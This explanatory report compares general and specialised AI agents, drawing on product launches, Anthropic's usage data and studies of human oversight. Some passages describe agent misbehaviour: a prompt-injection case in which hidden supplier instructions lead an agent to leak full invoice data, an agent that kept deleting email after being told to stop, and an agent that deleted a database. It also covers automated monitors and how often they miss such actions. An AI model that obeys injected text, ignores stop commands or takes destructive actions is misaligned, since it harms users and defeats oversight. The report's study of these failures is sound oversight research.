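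| Dots, September 2026 | A personal agent that stays on between conversations | A request, a schedule or something the dot notices by itself |

### A computer of its own

Before July 2025, OpenAI had two narrower agents. Operator could click and type on websites, but it could not analyse a subject in depth or write a detailed report. Deep research could write the report, but it could not use a website's controls or reach pages that required a login. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), many of the requests people gave to Operator were better suited to deep research. ChatGPT agent combined the two, so users no longer had to pick the right one.

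The new agent could read web pages as plain text, operate them through a visual browser, run commands in a terminal and fetch data directly from other services. These tools shared one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file, edit it with a command and open the result in the browser. The user could interrupt to change the task without losing the work so far.

OpenAI limited what the agent could change. Connectors to services such as Gmail let it find information, but before it could act on a site, the user had to take over the browser and log in. OpenAI did not collect what the user typed during the takeover, so the model never saw the password. The user had to watch some tasks, such as sending an email. OpenAI also trained the model to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. Training makes such behaviour likely but does not guarantee it. Salesforce later addressed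 this weakness by hiding tools from the model.

OpenAI acknowledged that the agent carried more risk overall than Operator, because it had more tools and more users. OpenAI advised people to disconnect any app that a task did not need. As a precaution, it applied the safeguards it uses for models with "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

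### Shared agents for recurring jobs

In April 2026, OpenAI released workspace agents as a research preview. They belong to a team, whereas ChatGPT agent worked for one person at a time. An employee describes a recurring job, and ChatGPT helps define the steps, connect the tools and test the result. The agent then runs on OpenAI's servers, and colleagues can use it in ChatGPT or Slack.

The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) are all fairly narrow. One agent checks employees' software requests against company policy and files a ticket when necessary. Another researches suppliers for signs of financial trouble or exposure to sanctions. OpenAI's accounting team built one that prepares month-end journal entries and reconciliations, along with the inputs and control totals a reviewer needs. An agent like this, working inside Slack with tools chosen for one job,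 fits the description of an integrated specialised agent, even though it was built with a general product.

It also takes less effort to build than such agents used to. Ankur Bhatt, who works on AI engineering at the software company Rippling, says a sales consultant there built an agent that researches accounts and posts briefs on deals, without help from an engineering team. Bhatt says the work used to take salespeople five or six hours a week. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, which includes no measure of the briefs' quality.

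Approval rules had also become more flexible. In 2025, the user had to watch ChatGPT agent send an email. A team that builds a workspace agent can now decide whether it must ask before sending an email, editing a spreadsheet or adding a calendar event. Administrators can restrict the tools available to each group of employees, inspect every run and suspend an agent.

### From the browser to the user's own files

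ChatGPT Work followed in July 2026, again for individual users but with a much wider range of actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that breaks a project into steps and works on it for hours. Through the desktop app, it can open local files and operate other programs by clicking and typing. It can also work in the user's regular Chrome browser. In OpenAI's example, it fills out a form on a site where the user is already signed in, which avoids the separate login that ChatGPT agent needed.

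An event can also start the agent's work. For example, a user might ask it to update a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. Since the user may be away when this happens, OpenAI added a safeguard called auto-review. One of OpenAI's most advanced models checks important actions involving connected tools before the agent takes them. This is meant to stop the agent from sharing sensitive information without authorisation.

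OpenAI says the product cut the time its own month-end close and forecasting take from days to hours. It does not say how many errors there were or how long employees spent checking the results.

### An invoice that nobody asked for

In 2025, Isa Fulford, who helped build ChatGPT agent, told Sequoia Capital that users still had to start every task. She wanted future agents to do things without being asked. Dots, which OpenAI introduced at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, are its attempt at this. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and at launch could connect to more than 4,000 apps. The first dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

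One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. With the controls that OpenAI has described, a job like this would go roughly as follows:

1. The writer gives the dot a goal, such as keeping his billing up to date. He connects his mail and documents and sets rules for what the dot may do alone.
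2. The dot looks for useful work in the background. Its tools for connected apps are read-only at this stage. It can find an email accepting an article and see that no invoice followed, but it can't send messages, change documents or control a browser.
3. It plans the job. It needs the agreed fee, the publication's billing address and an earlier invoice to copy the format from.
4. It prepares the invoice on its cloud computer, which is separate from the writer's laptop. He can open the dot's computer at any time to see its progress.
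5. Sending the invoice would share information, so auto-review checks the action against the writer's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements.
6. The dot asks the writer for approval and sends the email if he agrees.
7. It reports the result in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and the job appears as completed in its list of activity.

Read-only access limits the tools themselves, so it works whatever the model does. Auto-review relies on another model, which could make mistakes. Neither safeguard ensures that the invoice is right. If an old email gives the wrong fee, the dot may copy it, and the writer has to notice the error before he approves.

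According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), users can let a dot take an action independently, require it to ask for approval first, or forbid the action. Users must always do some sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password.

These rules make it hard to give a dot a single autonomy level, because it might work at L5 when it files documents and at L4 when it sends invoices. The rules also require the user to predict which actions could go wrong. If the writer lets the dot send all invoices without asking, he also authorises any that contain mistakes.

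### What changed by December

At launch, OpenAI offered dots only to adults on its more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK could not use it, and companies on the Enterprise plan had to switch it on. ChatGPT agent had also been unavailable in the EEA and Switzerland when it launched.

In late October, American Pro subscribers began getting access to their dots by text message. A dot can also text first when it has an update. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that the agents were available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan, including in the European countries previously left out. The agents are now on by default for Enterprise customers.

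dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that the dots can also connect to over 10,000 plug-ins and services, and can sign in to websites with passwords saved in services such as 1Password. In July 2025, users of ChatGPT agent had to type in each password themselves. Saved passwords are more convenient, but the user is less likely to be present when the agent signs in. American Plus subscribers can also authorise purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, and a new activity view lets users follow tasks and stop them.

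Other companies have released similar products. Meta launched its always-on assistant, Muse, on 8 September, three weeks before dots, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Muse dominated the app charts that month, and Digital Trends thought OpenAI had borrowed Muse's cartoonish style. Anthropic followed on 21 October with a research preview of Claude Duet, whose waiting list was initially open only to people in the United States. Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) described dots as "comparatively more polished" than Duet. Neither Muse nor Duet had reached European consumers when OpenAI expanded there. Launch dates and app charts measure availability and interest, so they are weak evidence of which agent does a job best.

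### When a message might change something

Users open the Payables Agent knowing that it works on invoices, but they may open ChatGPT for a recipe, a report or a change to a shared calendar, and they type each request into the same sort of box.

OpenAI recommends Chat for quick questions and Work for complete tasks. After the July launch, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* that it was unclear which features of Work were new and which mode suited which prompt. It said the distinction was probably too confusing for most of ChatGPT's nearly one billion users. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux admitted that the redesigned desktop app had made chats and projects harder to find and had not clearly shown how the most expensive settings affected people's usage limits.

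Chat and Work are also less separate than their names suggest. Conversations from both appear in one list of recent activity. Plug-ins work in both modes, and an October update improved how GPT-6 Pro uses them to carry out tasks in the Chat tab. The update also let several agents work in parallel on parts of a task. Since late October, people on every plan can connect their iCloud calendar and have ChatGPT update events.

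Suppose someone writes, "Thursday's meeting would be better at three." A chatbot might draft a message to the other people invited, while an agent with access to the calendar might move the meeting. The sentence could reasonably mean either, and the text box doesn't make clear which. An approval request would warn the user before the agent changed anything. But if the user has already allowed the agent to edit the calendar without asking, to avoid repeated questions, they lose that warning and might first learn of the change from a colleague's reply to the new invitation.

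Experienced users can also be unsure what the agent can do. When Willison, the programmer who collects definitions of "agent", tested ChatGPT Work, he found so little documentation that he asked the agent to list its abilities. According to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026), it listed 223 tools and 44 skills. Even a complete list would not help most people predict what the agent will do with a particular request. It would be more useful if the window showed, before the user presses send, which connected apps the agent could change.

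### The case for one agent

OpenAI's main argument for a general agent is that it can carry information from one part of a job to the next. Its example is turning customer research into a campaign brief, using the brief to create marketing material, and adapting that material for several countries. If each stage had a separate agent, somebody would have to pass on the results, and details could get lost. The bracket invoice is another example, since the explanation for the higher price may be in an email that an accounting agent cannot read.

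Access to more apps also increases the possible damage. A general agent is most likely to find the explanation if the clerk has connected everything, but in 2025 OpenAI advised users to disconnect any app a task did not need. She can't easily follow that advice with an agent that looks for work in the background, because she doesn't know in advance what the task will be. Limiting the agent to read-only access during that search reduces the risk, but the agent may still read confidential material.

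A second argument is that a general agent can do jobs that no developer planned for. OpenAI suggests that a dot could notice a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. Few companies would build a specialised agent for that. The use of Codex, which OpenAI made for programmers, is some evidence of demand for this flexibility. By July 2026, more than 5 million people used it each week, and more than 1 million used it for work outside software development. These figures don't measure how often it did that work well.

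The third argument is that a general agent gets better at many jobs whenever its model improves. Some of OpenAI's test results from 2025 are relevant here. SpreadsheetBench measures how well a system edits spreadsheets taken from real situations:

| System | Software used in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LibreOffice | 17% |
| OpenAI o3 | LibreOffice | 23% |
| ChatGPT agent | LibreOffice | 35% |
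| ChatGPT agent, editing the spreadsheet file directly | LibreOffice | 46% |
| Copilot in Excel | Excel | 20% |
| Humans | Not stated | 71% |

The general agent did much better than Copilot, Microsoft's assistant inside Excel. The difference between Excel and LibreOffice probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o scored about the same in both. But OpenAI tested its own agent, and both products have since changed. The agent also scored well below humans.

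Better models accounted for only part of the improvement. Direct access to the file added 10 points to ChatGPT agent's score, nearly as much as the 12-point gap between o3 and the agent without that access. Bhatt similarly said that the integrations, memory and user experience of workspace agents were harder to build than the model. Developers of specialised agents work on these things, and they can adopt new models too. The third argument therefore favours agents built on frontier models more than it favours general agents over specialised ones.

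ChatGPT agent, a general agent, also beat the specialised deep research agent at finding obscure facts on the web, which was part of what deep research was designed to do. It scored 68.9 percent on BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI developed, 17.4 points higher than deep research. OpenAI still kept the original deep research mode for people who wanted longer and more detailed answers.

### The cost of asking permission

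A general agent can take many more kinds of action than its user can write rules for, so it has to decide which of them need approval. Microsoft knew what the Payables Agent would be doing, so it could specify two points at which a person must always approve the agent's work. A dot, by contrast, might handle an invoice in the morning and a refund request in the afternoon.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI's December announcement that a dot is now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", which implies that earlier dots had repeated such requests. OpenAI says dots still check before important actions, but it gives no figures on how often they ask unnecessarily or fail to ask when they should. Making an agent ask less often overall could reduce the first kind of error but would increase the second.

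Approval also addresses only some of critics' concerns. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined OpenAI's early claim that users are "always in control" and warned that AI companies, and the data their agents collect, could become targets for exploitation. A person who approves every email a dot sends may still not know what the dot read while looking for something to do.

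### Dots for one kind of work

OpenAI has also developed specialist dots for companies. Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots* reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft to connect them to the governance and security controls in Agent 365, so that businesses can manage the dots with tools they already use.

A specialist dot and a personal dot may share much of the same technology, just as workspace agents and ChatGPT Work both build on Codex. In that case, "general" and "specialised" describe how someone has set up an agent, which readers can't reliably tell from the product name. If a company gives a specialist dot access to orders and bills and tells it to investigate mismatches, the dot becomes a specialised agent for the same kind of work as Microsoft's Payables Agent.

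It also matters whose account the agent uses. If a company gave a specialist dot its own identity, as Microsoft does with the Payables Agent, an administrator could block the dot's account without locking out the clerk. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, which would help suppliers see when a dot had written to them.

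## Claude Code and how people supervise an agent

Anthropic arrived at a general agent through Claude Code, a tool for programmers, whereas OpenAI gave a chat product the ability to act. A programmer describes a bug or a new feature, and Claude Code reads the relevant files, changes them and runs commands to test the result. Anthropic says the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so the company's records show how people behave when they work with an agent for long periods.

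### A programming tool that does general work

Claude Code works through a command line, which lets a user or program control a computer with text commands. Commands can rename files, convert documents, fetch data and start other programs. If no existing program does the job, the agent can write one. Suppose the clerk with the bracket invoice has two years of supplier bills in a folder. Claude Code could write a short script that reads each bill and lists the dates and prices in a spreadsheet, even though no developer gave it a tool for invoices.

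In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) calls Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He adds that users have to know what they are doing. Anthropic reports that its marketing and data teams had begun using Claude Code instead of chat for jobs with many steps.

In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which offers the same capability in a desktop app without the command line. The user gives it access to a folder and describes the result they want. eWeek's *Anthropic Just Turned Claude Code Into Cowork* gives the examples of sorting a messy downloads folder and turning screenshots of expenses into a spreadsheet. A Windows version followed in February. According to Anthropic's *Cowork*, the Windows version supports the same connectors as the Mac version, and users can write standing instructions for a particular folder.

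An agent can therefore have a specialised purpose without a specialised action space, so a company can't judge from an agent's purpose alone how much damage it could do. Microsoft's Payables Agent is specialised in both, because it handles invoices and can only prepare drafts. Claude Code has a specialised purpose, but its command line lets it do nearly anything its user could do on the same computer. Cowork is a general-purpose agent, but a person who shares one folder with it may give it less access than a programmer gives Claude Code.

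### What Anthropic found in its own records

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. Users could also let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom users gave it.

The researchers used two sets of data. One came from Claude Code, where they could follow a session from start to finish. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. This sample covered many more kinds of agent, but the researchers could not link the calls into whole runs. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the records, so they used Claude to classify them.

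To measure uninterrupted work, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already work more independently than users allowed. Users may also have been giving Claude bigger tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

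People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32 percent of interruptions), while 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not have asked at the right moments.

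Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the customers' tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Claude rated each call's risk from 1 to 10, and the great majority of ratings were low. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with some visible safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to involve a person. Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. In this sample, 0.8 percent of the calls, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

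Anthropic studied its own product and used its own model to do the grading. It concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, which suits a company that sells agents for long tasks. But the study also lists several explanations that would weaken its interpretation of the results.

Two surveys by university researchers provide an independent check, although they rely on what people say they do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others.

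### Three ways to supervise a run

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the run and interrupt it, or check the result at the end. Many people combine these methods. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent said they interrupt or redirect the agent, 52.3 percent check the finished result and 30.8 percent review changes step by step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows what each method can catch. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice data into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

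Approving each action lets the user stop the email before it is sent. This works well when the problem is visible in the request, such as a wrong address. Here the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has to remember what went into the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues tested such decisions with 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six harmful requests. With an ordinary approval prompt, participants approved 55 percent of the harmful requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. When the researchers also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, participants approved 32.5 percent but took 39 seconds. With a redesigned screen that linked the relevant steps, they approved 24.2 percent and took 33 seconds, though the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance.

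Users who must approve an agent's actions sometimes refuse useful ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve or block each of the 18 actions blocked 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the task. They spent about 142 seconds on this and also blocked about 6 percent of the actions the task required.

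**Watching and interrupting** lets the user see the run as a whole. The auditor in the example might notice the agent copying full invoice rows and stop it long before it writes an email. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers interrupted because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked.

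The user has to keep paying attention, though, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees ran several agents at once and could not tell what they were doing. The user may also interrupt too late to prevent a quick action, and interrupting helps only if the agent stops when told. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her email and carried on after she told it to stop.

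**Checking the result** takes the least attention during the run and suits work that the user can easily undo. If the agent had only drafted the email, the user could open the attachment and find the invoice rows, but once the agent had sent it, a check would come too late. Similarly, a later check could not have stopped Replit's coding agent from deleting a database.

Some of an agent's actions don't show in the result. An agent can read a file of passwords while writing good code, but only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or audited a log of its actions. Even visible work can be hard to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues,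 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily spotted faults that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the problem and were still highly confident.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97 percent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, though not necessarily to guard against danger, since people also reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

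Many users avoid permission requests altogether. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the permission prompt did not make the command's effect clear, with some cases in both groups. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file.

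A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one is harmful. A perfect reviewer accepts 99 and a user who always clicks "approve" accepts 100, but only the reviewer stops the harmful one. Someone who accepts 97 might have refused the harmful request and two harmless ones, but if she refused three at random, there is only a 3 percent chance that the harmful one was among them.

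To measure how well an approval gate works, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. They refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

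The table applies these rates, and those from Hossain and colleagues, to an agent that makes 100 requests a day for 20 working days, with one harmful request each day.

| Who reviews the requests | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful actions that go ahead in 20 days | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who accepts everything | 0% | 20 | Almost none |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 19 | Not reported |
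| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | about 17 | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants, ordinary prompt | 45% | 11 | about 27 minutes |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants, full log | 67.5% | 6 or 7 | about 64 minutes |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | about 2 | None |

The rows come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide. Hossain and colleagues' participants were only reviewing, and half of their requests were harmful, so they had good reason to read carefully. Anthropic's testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and may have cared less about it than real users would. Still, a person who is used to accepting requests stops very little. The approval step may even do harm if it leads employers to give the agent wider permissions because they assume someone is checking.

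### Replacing the person at the gate

The last row of the table describes auto mode, in which another model reviews the agent's actions, much as OpenAI's auto-review does for dots. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. Safe file edits and searches go ahead without a review. For riskier actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

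In the test with planted commands, the automated check blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But these commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17 percent. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

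Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that sending people fewer requests restores their attention. In one version, a model handled the routine actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved 46 percent of those seven. In another version, participants wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 requests on average. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40 percent among people who reviewed every action. Some of these actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have welcomed them. But of the 23 people whose rules led to a request to read private messages, 17 approved it.

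### Do experienced users still pay attention?

Anthropic's study found that experienced users auto-approve the agent's actions more often and also interrupt it more often. The company thinks they have learned to let the agent work and step in when necessary. These users may instead have stopped looking closely and interrupt only when something obviously goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for Anthropic's interpretation than it first appears. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but users on automatic approval have to interrupt it, so switching to automatic approval would by itself cause some increase. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who dislike the product may leave before they reach 750 sessions. The published curves are averages, so the people who approve automatically may not be the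 ones who interrupt.

It is also unclear whether more interruptions are a good sign. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this decline as progress too.

There is some evidence that people supervise agents more closely when the risk is higher. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6 percent of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once on automatic approval, but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. He is a customer whom Anthropic chose to feature, and the survey respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

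Wu and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that developers have not learned when to trust an agent. If they had, they should give it much more freedom in some kinds of work than in others. But differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1 percent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 27.6 percent. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so individual developers may still adjust in ways the survey missed. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not use more safeguards to make up for it. People working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did for six of seven types of action.

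Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

For individual requests, the evidence that people stop looking is stronger, because Anthropic's planted commands measured what testers did and not what they said. Experienced users may still be good at choosing which tasks to hand over. Several kinds of data would help separate the two explanations:

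- **Planted commands, by experience.** If experienced users have learned when to look, they should catch more dangerous commands than new users do. If they have stopped looking, they should catch fewer.
- **The timing of interruptions.** Users who are monitoring the agent should often interrupt before anything visibly fails. Users who have stopped looking should interrupt mostly after an error message or a broken result.
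- **Automatic approval, by risk.** Selective users would turn it off for production systems and confidential files, while habitual users would leave it on.

Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to avoid mistaking differences between users for learning. Anthropic's Claude Code records already contain much of the data on timing and risk. The comparison is harder because Anthropic changed the default, so people who started after August 2026 may never have had a period of approving every action.

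## What the 2025 AI Agent Index found in thirty products

Anthropic's records show how people use one company's agents. Outsiders rarely see such records, so for the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues collected what companies had published about their products. The index covers many more companies but contains much less information about what users do.

### How the researchers chose and described the products

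The researchers began by using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for agents, and ended up with 95 candidates, of which thirty qualified. To qualify, a product had to have the four properties of an agent, handle general-purpose tasks and work without any programming by the customer. It also needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, including its tools, the actions that need approval and any outside safety tests. Each researcher handled the same fields for all thirty products, which made the judgements more consistent, and a second person checked every entry. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments. They sent each company a draft to correct, but only 23 percent replied, and the companies behind four products made substantive comments.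 The entries describe the products as they stood on 31 December 2025.

### Chat, browser and enterprise products

Twelve of the products are chat applications, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five, such as Perplexity Comet, work mainly by operating a browser or a whole device. The other thirteen are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which businesses use to build agents for their own work.

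| | Chat (12) | Browser (5) | Enterprise (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical autonomy | L1 to L3 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 in use |
| Main actions | Varied tools; four command-line products edit files and run commands | Clicking, typing and moving between pages (all 5) | Updating customer records through connectors (8) |
| Approval | Three coding tools ask before sensitive steps such as file edits | Four products ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments | The customer usually decides during design |
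| Safety fields with no public information | 42 of 96 (44%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The autonomy ranges are approximate. The range for chat products describes Claude, Gemini and ordinary ChatGPT, which carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message, but Staufer and colleagues grade Claude Code, in the same group, at L1 to L4. Their evidence that users can hardly intervene while a browser agent is running comes from Comet and Browser Use, and the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product.

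The 2025 AI Agent Index found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in twenty of the thirty products. Four products that could act without supervision had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The last three are enterprise platforms. Some enterprise platforms only let a company stop all its agents or withdraw a deployment, so the company might have to shut down working agents to stop a faulty one.

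Protection against harmful actions also differed. Among consumer products, eight limited what the agent's tools could do, and seven described defences against prompt injection. Nine of the thirty products, mostly coding tools and browser agents, documented some form of sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment. Seven enterprise platforms described protections that customers could set up but did not document sandboxing. Nine products across all groups documented no protections.

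The last row of the table covers eight safety fields for each product. The researchers found no information for an average of 3.5 fields per chat product, 4.8 per browser product and 5.3 per enterprise platform. Companies that make enterprise platforms tended to publish data-security certificates instead of tests of how their agents behave. Of the 13 products that the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies as having the highest autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

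However, these totals count some missing information that matters less for safety. One of the eight fields records known incidents, and a blank there may only mean that nobody has reported one. Another records capability test scores, which aren't really safety information. Missing results from internal safety tests are more worrying, and 25 of the 30 products had published none.

### Why HubSpot's agents have two autonomy levels

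When an agent built on an enterprise platform goes into use, its builder's role changes, which also changes the agent's autonomy level. For example, a marketing manager might want one of the Breeze agents from HubSpot, a sales and marketing software company, to research each new sales contact and fill in missing details in the customer database.

1. She chooses a template and fills in its fields to tell the agent what to do. She doesn't have to write code.
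2. She chooses the agent's tools and decides whether it must ask before it acts. Breeze requires approval unless she changes the setting.
3. She sets a trigger, so that the agent starts whenever a new contact enters the database.

So far she has made most of the decisions herself, perhaps with suggestions from the software. Staufer and colleagues put Breeze at L1 to L3 during this stage, slightly above the usual range for enterprise platforms. Eight of the thirteen platforms offer AI help with the design.

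A new contact might then arrive at two in the morning. If the manager has let the agent work without approval, it researches the contact and changes the record while she is asleep. The agent is now at L5, although its model and instructions haven't changed. She made all her decisions before the run, and they apply to every later run too. If 300 contacts arrive in a month, the agent acts 300 times on her single decision about approval.

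Unlike the programmer of a fixed workflow, the manager has set only the goal, tools and permissions, so she may not foresee what the agent will do with an unusual contact.

Some platforms don't let their agents reach L5. According to the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents*, agents built with Zapier, which connects other companies' software, run at L3 to L4 because they ask the user for help when they get stuck or find the instructions ambiguous. Microsoft's Payables Agent is stricter because some of its approval steps are compulsory, whereas Breeze lets the customer remove the approval step.

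Breeze agents mostly work with a company's own databases and tools. Staufer and colleagues call this a natural sandbox because it limits effects on outsiders, but it gives the company itself less protection. If the agent replaced correct email addresses with wrong ones, the sales team might send confidential offers to strangers. Without a documented way to stop a run, the company would depend heavily on the permissions the manager chose at the start.

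### Who is responsible when three companies make one agent

Three companies share control of the manager's agent. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the template and the scaffold, and her employer supplies the instructions, permissions and data. If the agent damages the database, any of the three could be at fault.

OpenAI can test how the model generally behaves, but it may not know which tools the manager gave the agent or how closely the agent is supervised. HubSpot can test its templates but can't anticipate every use, and it may see only part of what happens in a customer's deployment. The employer knows what the agent is supposed to do but can't inspect the model, and it can't learn much from HubSpot's published safety information. HubSpot says an outside firm, PacketLabs, tried to break into the system, but doesn't give the methods or results.

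ChatGPT Agent has a simpler structure. OpenAI trains the model, writes the scaffold and runs the agent on its own computers, so it can investigate most faults itself. OpenAI still has little control over the websites and outside tools the agent uses.

Staufer and colleagues argue that this division leaves nobody clearly responsible, and that tests of the model alone may falsely reassure buyers. They are right about the tests, because a model that behaves safely in a chat window may cause harm once it can edit a customer database.

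Their claim about responsibility is less convincing from an injured customer's point of view. Jake Moffatt did not have to find out who had built Air Canada's chatbot, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A business that uses Breeze might likewise have to compensate its customers first. The division of responsibility would matter more afterwards, when the business tried to recover the money from a supplier or prevent the mistake from recurring.

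When more than one company is responsible for an agent, duties to outsiders can also go unmet. Enterprise platforms generally leave it to the business to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but the business may not realise that this is its responsibility. Of the thirty products, 21 had no documented default practice for telling people.

### What the thirty products leave out

The Index excludes agents confined to one domain, so it has no entry for a product like the Payables Agent. Its enterprise group consists of broad platforms on which customers can build narrow agents. For example, the group includes Agentforce but not the refund agent that an airline might build with it. The group is therefore a poor guide to specialised agents built into software.

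The researchers also described the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up on each platform. The L5 ratings therefore show what the platforms allow, which may be well above what most customers choose. For example, a company could use Breeze with every approval switched on.

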